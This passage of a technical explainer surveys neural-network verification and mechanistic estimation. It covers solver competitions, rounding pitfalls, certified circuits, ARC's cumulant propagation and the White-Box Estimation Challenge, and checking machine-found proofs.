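Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. In 3-SAT, one has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$ outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, their sum is zero exactly when every clause is true. A few more neurons can exclude inputs such as 0.5, because $A - \mathrm{ReLU}(2A-1)$ is zero only when $A$ is 0 or 1. A solver that could quickly decide whether any network of this kind can output zero could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

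The theorem is about the worst case over all possible networks. Trained networks can be much easier to verify, and developers can train them with verification in mind, for example by including the width of the intervals in the loss.

The field's first well-known application, from the same 2017 work, was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties checked is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Three hundred neurons allow about $10^{90}$ combinations of signs, but the solver could rule out most of them in large groups. The checks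 still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These properties restrict the advice, but good advice at each moment doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft respond over time. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for such closed-loop questions, in which the network controls a moving system.

### What solvers can handle

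The main comparison of solvers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers scheduled its seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the previous one, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The total time limit for each set was six hours. A sample shows the range:

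| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Property | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for turn advisories | 116 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for variants of a sentence | 20 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after slight pixel changes | 100 s |
| Image classifiers (ResNets) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after slight pixel changes | 100 s |
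| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same class after slight pixel changes | 480 s |

The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, had 138 million weights. Its verification problems ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. But the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. One set of problems included networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, which leaves a much smaller space to search.

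α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That is a real achievement for a program that knows nothing about how any of these networks work. It doesn't translate into a success rate for networks in general, since the people who proposed some of the problem sets had removed the easy cases.

None of the 25 sets contained a language model that writes text. The closest are the sentence classifiers, in which a larger model turns each sentence into 30 numbers and a small network classifies those numbers. The solver checks only the small network. For each sentence, the region it checks is the smallest box that contains a collection of reworded versions. The proof covers everything in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component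 to make verification easier.

### Robust answers and right answers

Most of these properties are forms of local robustness, which means that the answer doesn't change near a given input. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the claim is

$$\arg\max f(z) = \arg\max f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\|z-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value. For the vision transformers, $\varepsilon$ was 1/255, so each colour value in each pixel could change by one step out of 255. People would not see the difference.

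A network that answered "frog" to every picture would be perfectly robust. Checking against the correct label for $x$ rules out such a network, but the guarantee still covers only images very close to ones already labelled. The two vision transformers classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and proofs about the neighbourhoods of some of those images don't make the networks more accurate.

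To prove that a network can recognise frogs, one would need a rule that decides, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a frog, and nobody has such a rule. One of the competition's problem sets avoids this problem by using a second network. An image generator has to draw a vehicle at a requested distance, the second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges distances, the pictures may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

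Verification comes closer to certifying a capability when the right answer is defined. The cersyve problem set covers nine control tasks, such as keeping a system within safe limits. The solver has to show that a network's safety conditions hold throughout a bounded space of states, not just near a few examples. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and each state consists of two to six numbers.

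However, a definition alone isn't enough to certify a network's accuracy. A solver asked whether a typical max-of-four network is always right would correctly return a counterexample, which doesn't show how often the network is right. One would have to divide the inputs into groups and add up the sizes of the groups for which the solver finds a proof, much as the cubic proof does.

### The network that actually runs

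Like the compact proofs, solvers' proofs usually ignore rounding errors. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. So if a computer adds 1 to that number and then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different processors add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

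In 2025 this affected the competition's results. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting any counterexample that came within a millionth of breaking the property. Excluding SobolBox, which works by sampling and doesn't claim that its positive answers are proofs, the number of results marked as wrong or lacking a counterexample rose from 7 under the strict rule to 58 under the looser one across the other six tools. Many of these were probably claimed proofs of properties that held by less than a millionth, if at all.

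Some solvers, such as PyRAT, which came third, are designed to keep their bounds valid despite rounding. A developer can also require a margin, for instance by proving that the right answer leads by at least 0.01. But a margin helps only if it exceeds the rounding error, which someone has to bound too. If the developer later compresses the weights to save memory, the compressed network needs its own proof because it is a different network.

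Solvers can also contain ordinary bugs. VNN-COMP therefore includes a set of problems that each have a hidden counterexample, so a solver that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

A solver can also check an explanation. A circuit that passes the usual ablation tests may still fail on inputs or replacement values that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use solvers to rule this out within a stated region. They define two guarantees for a circuit $C$ in a network $G$:

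$$\begin{aligned}
\text{input-robust:}\quad & \|f_C(z \mid a) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \;\text{ for every input } z \text{ in the region} \\
\text{patching-robust:}\quad & \|f_C(x \mid a) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } a \text{ that the region can produce}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ is the activations outside the circuit, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. Input-robustness fixes $a$, for example at zero, and varies the input. Patching-robustness uses only a few reference inputs $x$ and lets $a$ be any activations that inputs from the region could cause.

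Solvers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger one. To check input-robustness, they give both halves the same input and use the solver to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching-robustness, they give the halves separate inputs, and the parts missing from the circuit take their activations from the full network. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing each part in turn, keeping a removal only if the solver can still prove that the outputs agree.

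When the same search used sampled inputs instead of a solver, only 46.5 percent of the circuits it found on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stayed within the permitted difference throughout the region. On images from a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5 percent did. All the circuits found with the solver did, as the method guarantees, and they were only slightly larger (19.2 parts instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10). However, finding a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with the solver, compared with a quarter of a second with sampling.

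They also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Consider a network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

For positive $x$, removing any one of the three terms changes the answer, so a search that removes one part at a time stops immediately. But the first two terms cancel, so removing both would leave a faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that condition, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of permitted activations is also permitted.

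Even then, the circuit need not be unique. In another of their examples, six nodes feed into an XOR, and the network's output always equals its second input, $x_2$. A single node that carries $x_2$ is a faithful circuit. So is a pair of nodes that carry $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, because their XOR is $x_2$. Neither circuit contains a smaller faithful one, and they suggest different accounts of how the network works. The guarantee is only that the circuit's outputs stay close to the network's in the stated region, so it doesn't show which account is true.

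### Proving that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead certify that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the procedure on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions. A part of the network enters the certified circuit only if, with 99.9 percent statistical confidence, the procedure selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs.

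Suppose someone now replaces $r$ of the examples. A run can change only if it kept at least one of them, which has probability $1 - p^r$, so the part's share of the vote can fall by at most that much. It keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, and solving for $r$ gives their formula:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

For images, the settings $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$ give $r = 1$, so the certificate covers one added, removed or replaced image out of 50.

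Anani and colleagues prove that such edits don't change the majority vote for each certified part, which is slightly weaker than their claim that the certified circuit is unchanged. A part selected in 96 percent of runs could drop to 56 percent after one replacement. It would still have a majority, but a new certification with the same threshold would leave it out.

The method doesn't need to verify the network itself, so it works on much larger models than solvers can handle. With GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it certified circuits against up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. This required $p = 0.99$, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37 percent of runs. If the deletions work exactly as described, a part can be selected in 95 percent of runs only if the procedure usually selects it even when no prompts are left.

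The certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, the best ordinary circuits kept 70 percent of the candidate parts and classified 83 percent of the images correctly, while the certified ones kept 34 percent of the parts and classified 95 percent of the images correctly. On a collection of photographs that fool most classifiers, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent.

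These scores are weak evidence about the mechanism. Each circuit belongs to one class, such as crocodiles, and the test used only images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. If the full network fails on 93 percent of the difficult photographs, a circuit that represents it faithfully should fail on them too.

In the circuit for digital watches, certification removed parts that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues see this as removing misleading cues, but if the network does use wrists to recognise watches, an accurate explanation has to include the wrist detectors. Conversely, if every photograph in the set showed a watch on a wrist, those detectors could be selected in nearly every run and certified even if the network doesn't need them to recognise a watch lying on a table.

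## Estimating performance from the weights without a proof

A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves uncalculated. In the max-of-four networks, this meant allowing for thousands of small errors that all have the same sign, though errors with unrelated signs would mostly cancel. Nobody can prove that the signs are unrelated, but if there is no known reason for them to match, it is much more reasonable to expect the errors to mostly cancel.

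Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named this kind of reasoning in their 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. It means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason not to, and then correcting the estimate. Number theorists have long worked this way. For example, around one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the chances for $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 191. But the two numbers are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate, and similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it to about one in 145. This agrees well with actual counts, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

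ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the idea to rare failures. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. A tester can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them. Observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Three million samples is a bare minimum, because the tester would see each condition only about once, but even 300 million is a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

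However, if a single hidden cause triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. In ARC's example, someone has studied the model closely enough to know that the conditions are independent. If someone only presumes independence, their estimate is only as reliable as their search for hidden causes.

### One neuron, then two layers

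Take a ReLU neuron whose input $z$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Negative inputs give zero, so the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,\sigma$$

A tester would need about 21,400 random inputs to get the standard error down to 1 percent of this value. If the input has mean $\mu$ instead of zero, the average output is

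$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left.

A second layer is harder because its inputs depend on one another. Let $x$ follow the standard bell curve, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is just the absolute value of $x$, so the true average of $y$ is 0.798. Someone who doesn't notice this can still get close by tracking more and more statistics:

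| Statistics tracked | Estimated average of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.871 |
| Covariance as well | 0.824 |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.802 |
| True value | 0.798 |

Each hidden neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If the two neurons were independent, their sum would have mean 0.798 and variance 0.682, and the formula above would give 0.871. But they are never active together, so their covariance is negative (−0.159). That reduces the variance of the sum to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.824. The sum also doesn't follow a bell curve, since it is never negative and has a long tail on the right. The third cumulant measures this lopsidedness, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.802.

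Cumulants are a family of statistics that begins with the means and the covariances. The third and all higher cumulants of a bell curve are zero, so they describe how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs and works out those of each layer from those of the layer before. Covariance propagation is the version that stops at second order. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ is easy, because it turns the means $m$ into $Wm$ and the covariances $C$ into $WCW^T$ exactly. The activation function is the difficult step. For two neurons with inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ that jointly follow a bell curve,

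$$\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i),\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k$$

where the coefficients $a_k$ depend only on each neuron's own mean and variance. If both means are zero, the first term is a quarter of the covariance of the inputs.

Wu and colleagues found that an algorithm can cut this sum short for two different neurons but not for a neuron paired with itself. In a random network with $n$ neurons per layer, the covariance between two neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1/16 for a width of 256, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the later terms in its sum don't either. The algorithm therefore handles repeated neurons separately, for example by calculating the variances exactly. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, making the network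 wider no longer reduced the error.

Using more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues reduce the running time by a factor of about $n$ by storing the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller tables.

### The matching sampling principle

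ARC judges its estimates against random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that deduction can always do at least as well.

The precise version splits the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The task is to estimate the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

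$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and the estimator is allowed about as much time as running those samples would take. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs.

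Without the context $c$, the explanation could contain the answer. For a max-of-four network, it could consist of the number 0.9992, and the estimator would only have to print it. If $c$ is the first three numbers and $x$ is the last, there are 262,144 contexts, each with its own average, and an explanation about as long as 8,320 weights is too short to list them all.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its answer from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition, but it gives an example. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average is about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because it has found nothing in the network that connects those 100 inputs to the others. It may run the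 network, but it can't treat the inputs it tries as typical.

ARC argues, roughly, that deduction does at least as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time but actually does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference has a structural cause, such as gates that share inputs, the explanation can include that cause. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, the explanation can list those ten bits and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

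The argument is appealing for cases like these, but for networks in general it relies on the no-coincidence principle, and Wu and colleagues describe the conjecture as bold. If the conjecture is true, someone could, for instance, estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play.

It also implies only that an explanation exists. A more useful version requires a second algorithm that tracks the network during training and builds the explanation in no more time than the training takes. This would roughly double the computation. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, since ARC intends it for use by an algorithm and does not expect people to understand it.

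The estimator doesn't check the explanation, which matters for certifying a network. ARC considers this acceptable because, under the conjecture, the estimates are accurate on average over training runs. But a regulator who received both the network and the explanation from a company would have no such assurance. Compact proofs are safer here because a false explanation can only weaken the bound.

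### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained MLPs. In their main experiment, the networks had four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, with weights and inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions. Each output averages zero across all such networks, but each individual network has its own average over its inputs, which the algorithm must estimate from the weights. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

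The best versions of the algorithm beat random sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage shrank with depth, from around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers to between 10- and 100-fold with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

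Their theorems show that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, deduction takes computation proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling, so it always takes less if the network is wide enough. But the theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The savings are also in arithmetic operations, not running time. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real machine because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

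The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Here the last activation function outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusually high value. Wu and colleagues gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30 percent. A tester with 5,695 samples would almost always see no such event and estimate zero. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

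Developers could also use estimates like these to train models. Ordinary training may never encounter a disastrous but very rare event, in which case it can't teach the model to avoid that event. A mechanistic estimate of the loss could include the event's probability even if the event never happened during training. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

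All this depends on the weights being random. A neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the difference. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, because a useful algorithm relies on specific combinations of neurons. ARC suspects that the estimator could use some kind of advice, updated at each training step, about which ones to track. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, is still missing, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

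### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The smallest trained networks are already a challenge. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent by far the longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and updates a hidden state $h$ after each:

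$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{hh}h_t + W_{hi}x_t\right), \qquad \text{logits} = W_{oh}h_n$$

The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and 10 weights, and it reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a version with handpicked weights that is always right:

$$\begin{aligned}
p^{\text{new}} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x - p + q) \\
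q^{\text{new}} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - x) \\
\text{logits} &= (p - q,\; q - p)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the values of the two hidden neurons, which start at zero, and $x$ is the number being read. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The logits are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. The first neuron ends up at $x_1 - x_0$ if that is positive, and the second at $x_0 - x_1$ if that is positive.

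The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two logits has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with coefficients that change between six regions of the plane. In four regions it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to see that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the boundary between the two answers slightly away from the line $x_0 = x_1$, and the network is wrong in the two thin wedges between them. Together the wedges cover an angle of about 1/2,048 radians out of a full turn of $2\pi$. Since the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the error rate is about

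$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether such an analysis amounts to full understanding. One adds up how surprising the checks in the explanation were and how surprising the network's accuracy still is afterwards, both in bits. A check that had an even chance of failing costs one bit, and a coincidence of one part in 2,048 costs 11. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. For the 10-weight network the account looks like this:

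| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculated error rate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied, but it doesn't calculate the amount of optimisation. The judgement that the network is fully understood is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

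Even so, the method can rule out bad explanations. One such explanation is the proof that runs a max-of-four network on every input. A random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right, so each correct answer carries about 6 bits of surprise. Over nearly 17 million inputs, this comes to about 100 million bits, while the weights can hold only 266,240 bits. The proof is valid, but it leaves almost all of this surprise unexplained.

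The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 weights. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many steps, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

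ARC has not managed the same for a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum falls only if that number was the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest number. ARC also used this principle to build a network by hand, which has 22 hidden neurons and is 99 percent accurate.

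But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its handmade network. It also did not work out how the small errors in its descriptions add up. It therefore has a partial explanation but no competitive estimate of the accuracy. It has posed finding such an estimate as an open challenge, and says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. The method has to work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights, so a single good guess wouldn't count.

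The recurrent network, with 432 weights, is harder than a max-of-four network with 8,320, partly because it applies ReLU ten times in a row. The max-of-four network has a single layer, which Gross and colleagues could split into a few tables. ARC's standard is also higher. Although a bound and an estimate serve different purposes, the compact proofs for the max-of-four networks aren't competitive with sampling by ARC's measure either.

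### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, invited others to improve on cumulant propagation. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. This share has a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute.

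AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the main contest began in June with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. These networks are eight times as deep as Wu and colleagues' main test networks. The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

Sampling has won so far on the public leaderboard for Phase 1, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of it. The prizes will depend on a re-evaluation of the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks, which the announcement still described as in progress in early October. More detailed figures come from participants. The fullest survey is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), a contestant who used a language model to help digest the write-ups.

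| Method | Type | Squared error ($\times 10^{-7}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | Deduction | 837 |
| keenanpepper's learned propagator | Deduction, learned from examples | 150 |
| Team Puffi's cumulant method | Deduction, fitted constants | 27 |
| Plain random sampling | Sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's fixed directions | Structured sampling | 2.4 |
| Team Puffi's corrected sampler | Structured sampling plus deduction | 1.9 |
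| Top public entry | Unpublished | 0.36 |

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* gives the figure for covariance propagation, which the organisers supplied as an example. The second figure is from *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, in which keenanpepper trained a program to do the propagation without any sampling. The entrants did not all use the same test networks or amount of computation, so small differences mean little. But the best documented estimator without sampling had an error four times that of plain sampling and 14 times that of Team Puffi's sampler.

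Structured sampling works well here because these networks have no biases, so doubling the input doubles every output. An estimator can therefore calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaces random directions with a fixed, evenly spread set. This made the error 2.7 times smaller than plain sampling's and used about 64 percent of the budget. The directions are the same for every network, so the method uses very little knowledge of any particular one.

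Deduction becomes less accurate with depth because errors accumulate. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier edition of the survey, one participant found that each layer passes on small errors in the previous layer's means without damping or amplifying them, and new errors are added. In the same participant's tests, the benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32. Another entrant found that multiplying covariance propagation's answers by 0.992 cut its error about threefold, but nobody has derived that number. Team Puffi also fitted constants to networks whose averages were already known from sampling, so methods like these rely less on deduction than they appear to.

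The large computation budget also favoured sampling. In jamesrahenry's tests at this width and depth, a basic analytic estimator was about as accurate as 512 random runs, which use the same amount of computation. A sampler can improve further by using the remaining 64,000 or so runs in the budget, but the analytic estimator can improve only by tracking more cumulants, which helps little at this depth. Another participant calculated that even an estimator with the exact means and covariances at every layer would have come only about fifth.

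Deduction was more useful when combined with sampling. Team Puffi used a deductive estimate of the ninth layer to measure how unrepresentative its sample was, then corrected the final answer for the difference. This reduced the error by 17.6 percent, with a confidence interval of 8 to 26 percent.

The top public entry is harder to interpret because its author has not explained it. The organisers had removed two still better entries in a final rescoring. Another participant claims to have proved that, for very wide networks, no fixed set of about 66,000 directions can do noticeably better than the best known one unless some of them count negatively. The top entry's error is about a fifth of what such sets achieve. jamesrahenry therefore suspects that it adapts to each network's weights, which would make it partly a white-box method. The documented entries are a biased sample. One participant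 counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, and almost none had a write-up.

### Shape, training and inputs

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most about

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the width, $K$ is the highest order of cumulant, and $c_K$ depends only on $K$. The ratio $L/n$ was 1/64 in their main experiment and 1/8 in Phase 1. With third-order cumulants, an eightfold increase in the ratio makes this limit 512 times larger, so the poor results for deduction in Phase 1 are roughly what the conjecture would lead one to expect.

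For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd switched to networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, returning the ratio of depth to width to 1/64. It said the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines a form of covariance propagation, weighted at three quarters, with sampling, weighted at one quarter, and reports an error about 25 percent below its baseline. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also sets aside a prize in each phase for the method that most improves understanding, with a preference for deductive ideas over heavy sampling and fine-tuned constants. Favoring deductive methods is a sensible way to develop new algorithms, but a win for them in Phase 2 would show that they work for networks of this shape and would not change the result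 at 32 layers.

The shape of real models may not be the main obstacle. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128. Training is a much bigger problem. So far the evidence on trained networks comes mostly from ARC, which succeeded with 10 weights, nearly succeeded with 32 and partly explained the network with 432. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

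Another difficulty is that cumulant propagation has to start from the cumulants of the input distribution. These are trivial for a bell curve and could be manageable for a board game or a simulated physical system. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem, and text is one such input. An estimator for a language model would have to learn the input statistics from a sample of text, so errors in that sample would carry over into the estimate even if every later step were deductive.

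## Letting machines find explanations and check proofs

ARC's researchers have not managed to fully explain a network with 432 weights, so nobody is going to explain a large language model by hand. Programs would have to do most of the searching for explanations, and some of those programs would themselves be neural networks that nobody understands. We could still use their answers if we could check them, and checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A 3-SAT puzzle with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, but anyone can check a proposed solution by reading each clause once, even if it came from a buggy program or a dishonest person.

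*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard formal version of this idea. A prover, which may take exponential time, produces a certificate that a verifier must check in polynomial time. The prover can be anything, because the verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on how the prover works.

The asymmetry is weaker for some claims about networks. If a solver finds an input that breaks a property, anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. But a proof that no such input exists may have to cover every case into which the solver divided the problem, and there can be billions.

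### What people still have to trust

A successful check is reliable only if the checker is correct, the specification states the intended property, and the network in the proof matches the network that runs.

The checker is usually the easiest part to trust. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant for AI-generated mathematics, checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. A bug elsewhere in Lean may cause it to reject a valid proof, but it can accept a false theorem only if the kernel is wrong.

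Ensuring that the proof applies to the network that actually runs is harder. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually write a network in one program, export it to another format for verification, and run it with a third piece of software. An exporter that records a single run can miss a branch that the run did not take. Other common mistakes involve padding, attention masks, or the order of an array's axes. The exported network still works well enough to verify, but the proof is about a different computation.

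This could happen even to a max-of-four network. Suppose the deployed software reserves token 0 to mark the start of a sequence and shifts every number up by one. The proof of 95 percent accuracy would still hold for a network that reads 55 as token 55, but it would not cover the deployed system, which reads 55 as token 56.

### Pruning a network down to a circuit

Automated circuit discovery, or ACDC, does the most tedious part of finding a mechanism, which is testing connections one at a time. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one part to each later part that takes its output as input. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

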